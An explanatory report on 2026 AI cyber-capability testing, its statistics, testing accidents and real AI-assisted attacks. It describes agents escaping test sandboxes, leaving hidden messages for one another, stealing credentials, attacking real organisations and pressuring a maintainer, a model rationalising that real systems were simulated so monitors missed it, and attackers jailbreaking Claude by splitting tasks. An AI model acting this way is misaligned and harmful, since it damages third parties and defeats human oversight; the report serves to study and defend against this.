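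"Safeguards off" also has more than one meaning. In the tests that led to its accidents, Anthropic had removed the filters that screen a released model's work but kept the model's safety training. A "helpful only" version also lacks that training, so it would probably refuse less and score higher.

The time allowed for testing can also affect the results. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that a voluntary US scheme gives government testers up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. Its predecessor's median attack on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, took 42.6 hours. Testers can run many attacks at once, but if the first batch reveals a fault in the set-up, four days leave time for only one more batch.

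### Why a failure proves less than a success

Taking over a network in a test shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail for reasons other than a lack of skill, such as a task with no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark described earlier, had never been solved by any of the company's models. If all 198 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 78%.

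Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't take over a certain network, and that if it can, each run has a 40% chance of success. One success would prove that the model has the ability, but one failure would only lower the probability that it does from 50% to 37.5%, since (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375. Five failures in a row would lower it to about 7% if the runs were independent, but they aren't independent if the same faulty scaffold ruined all five.

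A successful result can also be misleading if nobody checks how the model got the answer. During the Hugging Face accident, most of the agents already had the right flag because they had worked it out from the benchmark's public code. OpenAI's grading program didn't check whether a model had used the intended flaw, so it would have accepted those flags.

### What ten runs can show

Long attacks are expensive to test, so many of the best-known results come from only about ten runs. An exact 95% interval is the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced the observed result. If the true rate were at the lower limit, a result at least this good would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, a result this bad or worse would be equally rare.

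For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower limit p solves p¹² = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%. The other limits follow the same rule but take more arithmetic.

| Model and range | Runs solved | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
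| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, their nine successes would still split at least this heavily in favour of the later one about 18% of the time. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten runs, but ten runs are too few to rank it against either checkpoint. AISI would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%.

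The two Astra models can't be ranked by success rate either. Their times and costs are more informative, because each run provides a measurement rather than only a success or failure. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, is much more reliable. Even if Sol had only five runs, its interval would end at 52%, well below the lower end of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

These intervals account only for chance variation between runs on one cyber range, not for the differences between that range and a real network. They are also valid only if the runs are independent, and in some tests that summer the runs turned out not to be.

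### The summer of 2026

The most serious accident began at OpenAI while the company was running ExploitGym on several models, mainly an internal research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters it uses on released models. The models had no direct internet access, only an internal service for installing software.

Agents found flaws in that service, used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet through it. They then searched for the test's answers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. There they ran commands on dozens of servers and took login credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster.

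OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment built by its partner, Irregular, gave them access.

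In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after working out that the company was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

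AISI's accident was different because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access so that models could download tools. From 25 to 28 July, models working on two of its ranges took actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI was testing seven models with the developers' misuse filters off. Only two of them took these actions, with 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

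In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent singled out two unconnected developers because of coincidental matches. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must be Mythos 5's. That is 21% of its 43 runs, with an exact confidence interval of 10% to 36%. The true uncertainty is larger than this interval because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and instructions in public for others to find, and later agents used them.

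### Who noticed

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage of the software service in early July didn't understand what that meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had caught an AI intruder.

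AISI reacted faster, stopping every run within an hour of an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the activity had been going on for about three days. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the tests themselves.

Anthropic didn't notice its accidents until it looked for them, and the first two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed them either. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta disclosed similar accidents. Many of the companies' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands more escapes over the summer.

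### Skill on real systems

OpenAI (2026) concluded that the skills models show in simulated attacks carry over to real systems, and that models can find new ways into those systems without seeing the source code. This is hard to dispute after the incident at Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team. It also answers part of the objection that AISI's ranges are artificial.

The agents did have unusual advantages. Many of them pooled their work over several days, they used very large amounts of reasoning, and they started from credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. They were also caught, and Hugging Face did much of the detection and analysis with its own AI. According to Siddik, commercial models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators from analysing the attack because the safeguards couldn't distinguish them from attackers.

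Anthropic's cases are more relevant to Tarn Valley Water, the fictional utility. The models mostly needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the victims didn't notice. A utility with an unpatched gateway and nobody on watch at night could easily have been one of the victims.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from these accidents, because nobody has counted the real systems that agents tried and failed to enter. Siddik points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures also don't show how often such accidents recur. None of the accidents described here involved a plant controller.

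### Real or simulated?

In July, Anthropic said its accidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Its models had written that the systems they were attacking were simulated, as their instructions had suggested. Anthropic has since revised its assessment and says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

The most troubling case is Mythos 5, which wrote early in the run that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic edited the evidence and reran the model from points in the record. Stronger hints that the systems were real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single pieces of the evidence without the earlier context were much more likely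 to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

Models may recognise a test, or wrongly think they are in one, and behave differently as a result. This matters less for tests of skill than for tests of conduct, since a working exploit demonstrates skill whatever the model believed about its surroundings. Tests of conduct are meant to show what a model will do when the consequences are real, which they can't do if the model thinks nothing is at stake.

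Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 accident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30%. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In another test, which measured attempts to escape the test environment, Mythos 5.1 made none. Neither result is a reliable estimate of what Mythos 5.1 would do on a real network.

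Testers can make simulations more convincing, question a model afterwards, or check its internal activity for signs that it doesn't believe what it wrote. Each method has limits. When questioned, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Its internal activity only weakly suggested that it didn't believe what it had written. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't led the company to expect misconduct this severe.

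### Making the tests safer

The test settings that reveal the most skill also make accidents more likely. OpenAI found that agents using the most reasoning were the main cause of its accident, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another were among the 198 that no model had solved. Some of AISI's prompts had wrongly led agents to think no solution existed within the rules, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. This risk will probably grow, because testers need harder tasks and bigger budgets as models master the easier benchmarks.

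OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, tightened the isolation of its tests and put much more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. AISI now has to justify giving a test access to the internet. It is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. According to iTnews, AISI has also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and resumed them with a program that blocks attempts to escape. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes rules for outside testers, who should keep tests off the internet by default, confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and check that the task can be solved. Testers should also phrase restrictions as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which are still clear if the connection turns out to be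 open. If the prompt instead says "you do not have internet access," an open connection makes that statement false and may convince a model that the real internet is part of the exercise.

A model's reasoning can mislead the monitors that check its actions. When Anthropic ran an existing after-the-fact monitor on the Mythos 5 accident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic tested them on accidents it already knew about.

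A model in a sealed test, without internet access, may also perform worse than it would in a criminal's hands, because a human attacker can look things up and download tools.

### Official guidance

In October, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. Hacking, unauthorised payments and unauthorised control of physical equipment can all count. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. The event OpenAI's staff saw in May would probably have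 counted as at least a near-miss.

The agencies tell testers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. Testers should give agents only the access they need, limit network connections to an approved list, be able to shut an agent down quickly and, where possible, use each test machine only once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a case that fits this advice, in which another OpenAI model found a secret key left over from earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator rights. After an incident, testers should verify the containment before restarting, and tell the affected parties, the government and the public.

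Johnson notes that the agencies also want independent auditors, and want executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project. He reads the document as a warning against relying only on AI to monitor AI. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier developers do almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read.

Australia's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November. It covers tests of AI's hacking skill and tests of AI for use in an organisation's own defences. It is written for readers including operators of critical infrastructure, and advises them to work out before testing how an agent could misuse its tools or network access, issue credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

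That warning would apply if Tarn Valley hired a company to test its office network with an AI agent. The agent could reach the pumps through the engineer's workstation, and disconnecting the workstation before the test would protect the plant better than telling the agent to stay away.

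## Attacks seen in the world and official threat assessments

Criminals and spies were using AI models against real organisations well before the testing accidents of summer 2026. Models in tests can find zero-days and take over a carefully built network, but the attacks investigators have described mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and other familiar weaknesses.

### What the AI did and what people did

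In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and built the software that ran the model. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company.

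Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. A decision such as choosing a target may take only a few minutes and still matter more than thousands of automated requests. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. XBOW later noticed that Mythos Preview also tended to overstate its findings.

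A second, unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 and did much of the technical work with Claude and GPT-4.1. Dragos examined the intrusion at Monterrey's municipal water utility. According to Help Net Security, Claude wrote the attacker's main program, a 17,000-line script for use after the break-in, and improved it during the attack. Claude also identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target.

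The attacker then told Claude to attack the gateway. Claude tried password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts), but the utility's passwords were strong enough to stop it. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway. This fits AISI's results on its industrial range, Cooling Tower, which no model completed until the spring. An attacker with a newer model might get further, although strong passwords would still stop password spraying.

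The low-skilled attacker of February 2026 needed much less from AI, because they logged in to weakly protected devices with stolen passwords. GAO says the login details came from past incidents, so the attacker could have broken into any one device without AI. The AI services probably helped mainly by making a widespread campaign manageable for this attacker.

GAO also describes a case from June 2026 in which attackers built a laboratory for testing ways to hide malware. Several AI agents collected techniques from published security research, tried them against different security products and reported the results. This case makes GPT-6 Astra's mediocre evasion score less reassuring, because an attacker with a laboratory can fail many times in private and take only the version that worked to the victim's network.

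None of these cases shows how much the AI added, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have achieved without it. A controlled trial can answer that question for novices, but it needs many participants. Suppose 12 of 40 volunteers broke into a practice network with a model's help, and 6 of 40 did so without it. A gap that large would arise by chance more than a tenth of the time even if the model made no difference. By the time researchers had recruited several hundred people and published the result, the model might be two generations old. Such a trial would also be weak evidence about a state hacking team, whose members need speed more than instruction.

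### The European Commission and the UK benefits department

Two attacks on governments in late 2026 received far more attention than the earlier cases, but officials have published much less about them. Martin reports the first in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026), written for the cybersecurity news outlet The Record, and the second in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026).

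| | European Commission | UK Department for Work and Pensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First detected | 22 October | 26 November |
| What officials confirmed about the attack | Attackers used AI tools | Somebody deliberately tried to get unauthorised access |
| What rests on suspicion or unnamed sources | The tool was ARTEX, a free AI hacking platform | The attack's speed and nature suggested AI |
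| Data | No evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly, though the Commission notified some individuals | No evidence that the attackers got personal details |
| What officials had not disclosed by 1 December | The attackers' identity and motive | The attackers' identity and what the AI did |

The evidence of AI use is stronger in the Commission's case. Its spokesperson said without qualification that the attackers had used AI tools (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*, 2026). An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified the tool as ARTEX. This is plausible, because a published tool can leave recognisable traces and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX, but it isn't an official finding. The spokesperson also called the campaign "AI-generated",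 but that doesn't establish that the AI ran it alone.

The British government gave two slightly different accounts of the attack on its benefits department on the same day. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools, and then said the government was confirming an "AI-enabled attack". His office said only that these features suggested AI. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary scanning programs also work much faster than people. The government may have better evidence that it hasn't released, but nobody outside the government can tell whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

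The disruption is also a poor measure of what the attackers could do. The Commission reportedly had trouble with payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days, but it had taken several services offline as a precaution. The benefits department did the same. Pylas (2026), in *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, notes that the department kept paying pensions and benefits as normal. A cautious defender can therefore turn a small intrusion into a long outage, and may be right to do so until it knows how far the intruder got.

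### Attacks on water and power

Since at least March 2026, a group that CISA and other US agencies believe has links to Iran has attacked industrial controllers in American water systems, energy facilities and government sites. The attackers install the manufacturer's own configuration software on rented computers and use it to connect to controllers that their owners have left open to the internet, so they need no exploit. The FBI found that the group had copied project files from the controllers and changed the data on operators' screens.

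Help Net Security's account of these attacks doesn't mention AI, and the method doesn't require it. The US agencies' August warning about AI-generated scripts shows that some attackers are trying to use AI against this kind of equipment, but it doesn't show that AI played a part in the attacks on water systems. The attacks still matter to Tarn Valley Water, the fictional utility, because an attacker could bypass its office network if its engineer had connected a controller directly to the internet for convenience.

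Other serious attacks on infrastructure have no reported AI role either. The UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's estimate that 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. In autumn 2026, attacks on software used by supermarkets across Europe also affected British meat suppliers, whose fridges warmed up overnight. Pylas mentions these attacks alongside the one on the benefits department but doesn't attribute them to AI.

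### From no visible rise to a marked rise

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

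When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed out that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. He warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

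Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model run hacking tools by itself. Security teams originally built such frameworks to test their own defences. ARTEX was the most prominent, and the NCSC named five others. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency had not seen the frameworks exploit any new kinds of weakness, and the agents used tools a typical attacker would already have.

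The two November statements can both be true, because they measure different things. The first compares exploitation with the flood of newly patched flaws, and the second concerns attacks in which AI helped, including those that used a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs. Attackers may also have switched to AI without attacking more often. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, or about 153 a month. If AI's share of those went from 5% to 20%, the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise from about eight a month to 31 while the total stayed the same. (Both percentages are invented.)

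Better detection may also account for some of the rise, since investigators who have learned to recognise ARTEX will find it more often. The NCSC's statement, as Martin reports it, includes no figures that would show which explanation is right. The annual review's counts don't cover the reported rise, which began just after they end on 31 August. For that year, the NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant and helped with 337.

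Faster attacks would put Tarn Valley at greater risk even if the total number of attacks did not rise. The NCSC says that agentic frameworks search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. The access key that Tarn Valley's engineer left in a public file might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes.

### What the official forecasts mean

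Alongside the review, the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the period to 2028. Its forecasts use a fixed British government scale, on which "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, "highly likely" roughly 80 to 90%, and "unlikely" 25 to 35%.

| Forecast | NCSC's term |
| --- | --- |
| AI will multiply attackers' skill | Almost certain |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely |
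| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors | Highly likely |
| AI will fundamentally change hostile actors' goals | Unlikely |

The last two judgements come from the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review. Horne said that China highly likely has the intent to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and is the state best placed to do so, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). China has repeatedly denied similar accusations. Intent is different from a decision to attack, so Horne's statement isn't a forecast that China will attack.

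The infrastructure forecast is consistent with a low risk for each operator. A single ransomware attack on one British utility's billing system could fulfil it if the malware used AI in some way. If the UK had 1,000 infrastructure operators, each with the same independent chance p of such an attack by 2028, an 85% chance of at least one attack would mean that 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.85, so p would be about 0.2%.

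That figure is probably too low for Tarn Valley. Operators' risks aren't independent, because they buy the same gateways and software, and an attacker who runs many copies of an agent can try every operator in one night. If attacks come in groups of 20, the same 85% corresponds to a risk of about 4% for each operator. The NCSC's forecast is therefore a reason to prepare for an attack, but a utility can't use it to work out how likely an attack on its own systems is.

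*National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to speed up and extend existing techniques, rather than to hand over whole attacks to autonomous systems. GAO agrees that AI's main effect has been to magnify traditional attacks, but it puts more emphasis on autonomy and lists agentic AI that carries out several stages of an attack with minimal human input among the emerging trends. AISI's Zero Energy results show that models can carry out an entire attack from inside a network. The NCSC's expectation therefore seems to be based more on what attackers will find worthwhile than on what models can do, and it could quickly become outdated if attackers find that supervising a model adds little.

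Views within the NCSC also differ somewhat on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The annual review argues that defenders have a lasting structural advantage because they own their networks and can change them. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more for now. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defender's program often lacks one. A mistaken patch or firewall rule can also shut down the system it was meant to protect.

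These views are compatible if the advantage takes years to build. Chismon's point also applies to the tests, since a capture-the-flag task depends on this kind of clear signal. High scores on these tasks show what models can do in the part of the contest that suits them best, but not that an AI defender could safely run Tarn Valley's network at night.

### Where tests and attacks agree

Real attacks confirm several things that the tests had suggested. Models are cheap and can carry out long sequences of steps with little supervision, as Claude did in the espionage campaign. The NCSC finds agentic frameworks easy to detect, which matches the alarms and decoys that models set off in AgentCyberRange, the public set of simulated networks. The agency warns, however, that future frameworks may be harder to detect. In both tests and real attacks, models' reports of their own success need checking.

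The evidence conflicts on new techniques. Mythos Preview and the Astra models can find zero-days, and on Zero Energy the Astra models worked out previously undocumented attacks. The NCSC saw no such techniques in the attacks behind its November warning, and it said that good basic security could have prevented nearly all of those attacks. No one has publicly linked an AI model to a long power or water outage.

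### Why attackers aren't using the newest skills

The simplest explanation is that attackers don't need zero-days. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application or remote service, phishing, or misusing a valid account. Even state-linked attackers often used flaws that already had patches. A criminal who can log in to Tarn Valley with a stolen password gains nothing from a zero-day, and using one risks revealing it to people who could fix it.

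The summer's testing accidents support this explanation better than a survey of criminals could, because even some of the world's most capable models got into real systems mostly by using basic techniques. The use of basic techniques in a real attack is therefore poor evidence that the attacker or the model couldn't have used more difficult ones.

Safeguards probably explain part of the gap. The NCSC says that attackers run their frameworks on cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers, which suggests that at least some can't easily get what they want directly from developers. But attackers would also favour open models for their price, and safeguards didn't stop the espionage group or the Monterrey attacker from using Claude. Safeguards seem to have made misuse more difficult and easier to discover without preventing it.

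Delay also makes the conflict between test results and known attacks look larger than it is. The espionage campaign and the Monterrey intrusion took place before Mythos Preview existed, while the most striking test results come from models that OpenAI released in September and November 2026. OpenAI first gave approved users access to those models' most advanced hacking abilities, and open-weight models take some months to catch up. Attackers also need time to build a new model into their tools, and investigators need time to find out what happened. Comparing November's tests with the attacks known in December therefore partly compares two generations of models.

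Under-reporting is harder to assess. Defenders disproportionately notice noisy attacks, which may also be the least inventive. Suppose attackers made 100 noisy attacks with known techniques and 50 quiet ones with zero-days, and defenders noticed 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. The records would then contain 80 noisy attacks and five quiet ones, so novel techniques would seem to account for 6% of attacks when the true share was a third. Such under-detection is plausible, since some victims of Anthropic's testing accidents hadn't noticed them.

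Some victims also keep quiet about attacks they notice. O'Sullivan describes a British bill that would make regulated organisations report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours, which should improve the count in a few years. But secrecy and poor detection can hide spying and theft much more easily than sabotage. If an AI-assisted attack had left 30,000 people without water for several days, the outage would be public knowledge, even if investigators took months to establish the AI's role.

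If attackers use old techniques because these still work, they will change techniques once defenders block the old ones. If Tarn Valley patched its gateway, required a second login check and took its controllers off the internet, it would be safe from most of the attacks the NCSC has seen. The remaining attackers would have a reason to use the skills that the tests measure.

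## How soon a tested capability becomes freely available

A criminal who wants GPT-6.2 Astra's full hacking ability has to steal the model or get past OpenAI's safeguards. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, the criminal can download that model instead. Testing a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, therefore gives defenders advance notice of what attackers may later run themselves.

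### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters when someone finds a new jailbreak, or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes a model's weights (the parameters learned in training). The published model keeps its refusal training, but this is often easy to remove, and nobody can recall the copies or see what people do with them on private machines.

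Open weights also help defenders. A contractor for Tarn Valley Water, the fictional utility, could run an open model on a local computer to look for weaknesses in the network plans without sending the plans to an AI company.

Defenders can lose part of their head start even before an open model catches up. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but within a month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Because GPT-5.5 was not an open model, OpenAI could at least block requests and close accounts.

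### Finding the closed model that matches

AISI measures the delay by running the same tests on open and closed models. For each open model, it finds the earlier closed model that did about as well and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published results for two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
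| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (simulated company network) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's overall estimate of the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside the new range, so the estimate describes the leading open model better than open models in general.

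The range of estimates mostly reflects the difference between two kinds of test and isn't a statistical confidence interval. AISI considers the cyber ranges weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker who adjusts the software around a model could see a shorter delay.

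A given delay matters more when models improve quickly. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a closed model that is 4 to 7 months ahead of open models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

The open models were also cheaper. At their developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would help little if V4-Pro got stuck at the same step every time.

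### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment between those dates. On The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

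It is hard to put a single number on the delay because it depends on which model is used for the comparison. K3 averaged 17 steps, between Opus 4.6's 16 and Mythos Preview's 22. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Mythos Preview in April, so K3 was roughly three to five months behind.

K3 was much further behind at writing exploits, scoring 32.2% on ExploitBench against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes based K3's overall cyber score on this benchmark alone, which made it less certain than other models' scores.

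Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* may help explain the difference. It found that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting public exploit techniques, building its own tools and checking each stage before going on. These skills are useful on a weak network with known flaws, but ExploitBench requires a model to get through V8's defences, and adapting a published technique may not be enough for that.

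### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in November. On 8 December AISI reported that the model performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) uses Mythos 5 to represent the frontier of closed models in June 2026, although Anthropic has since released stronger models. The detailed results below come from Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

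| Range | Set-up | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small network with antivirus on every machine, signed traffic and weaker login methods disabled | Finished 3 of 10; average step 20 of 23 | Finished 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside, with one vulnerable website to attack; machines are patched and accounts have fewer rights | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
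| Zero Energy | No planted route | Finished 0 of 12 | Finished 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the small differences between the two models could be due to chance. Both failed on Zero Energy, but that is only weak evidence that they are equally capable. A model with a 25% chance of success per attempt would fail 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time, so neither model could attack that network reliably, though either might occasionally succeed. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs.

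Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro to customers about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the delay had broadly held. Attackers who wanted to run the model on their own machines had to wait until the weights came out, nearly five months after Mythos 5. AISI published its results about a month after that, too late to give advance notice to anyone waiting for its confirmation.

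AISI is more concerned about the level of ability that is now openly available, because the closed models of spring 2026 had made some of the largest jumps it has seen. Doing Life is better protected than Tarn Valley, and the exposed website in the advanced version plays much the same role as the utility's unpatched gateway. Each of K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42.

AISI had to test Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, but tested the open model K3.1 Pro as released. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so an attacker wouldn't need to modify it to avoid refusals.

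The remaining gap would have been hard to predict from a general benchmark. K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were far apart on Zero Energy, but *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that they scored 55 and 53, respectively, on a broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

### Removing attack material from training

Moonshot deliberately made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with more training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the released version's training but kept ordinary coding tasks.

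To measure the effect, it compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. The models had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with standard defences switched on. They received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. The version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

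The removal lowered the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failures. K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The model evidently learned most of this skill from ordinary programming, or from material Moonshot missed. Removing much more might have made the model worse at coding, which is what most customers want it for.

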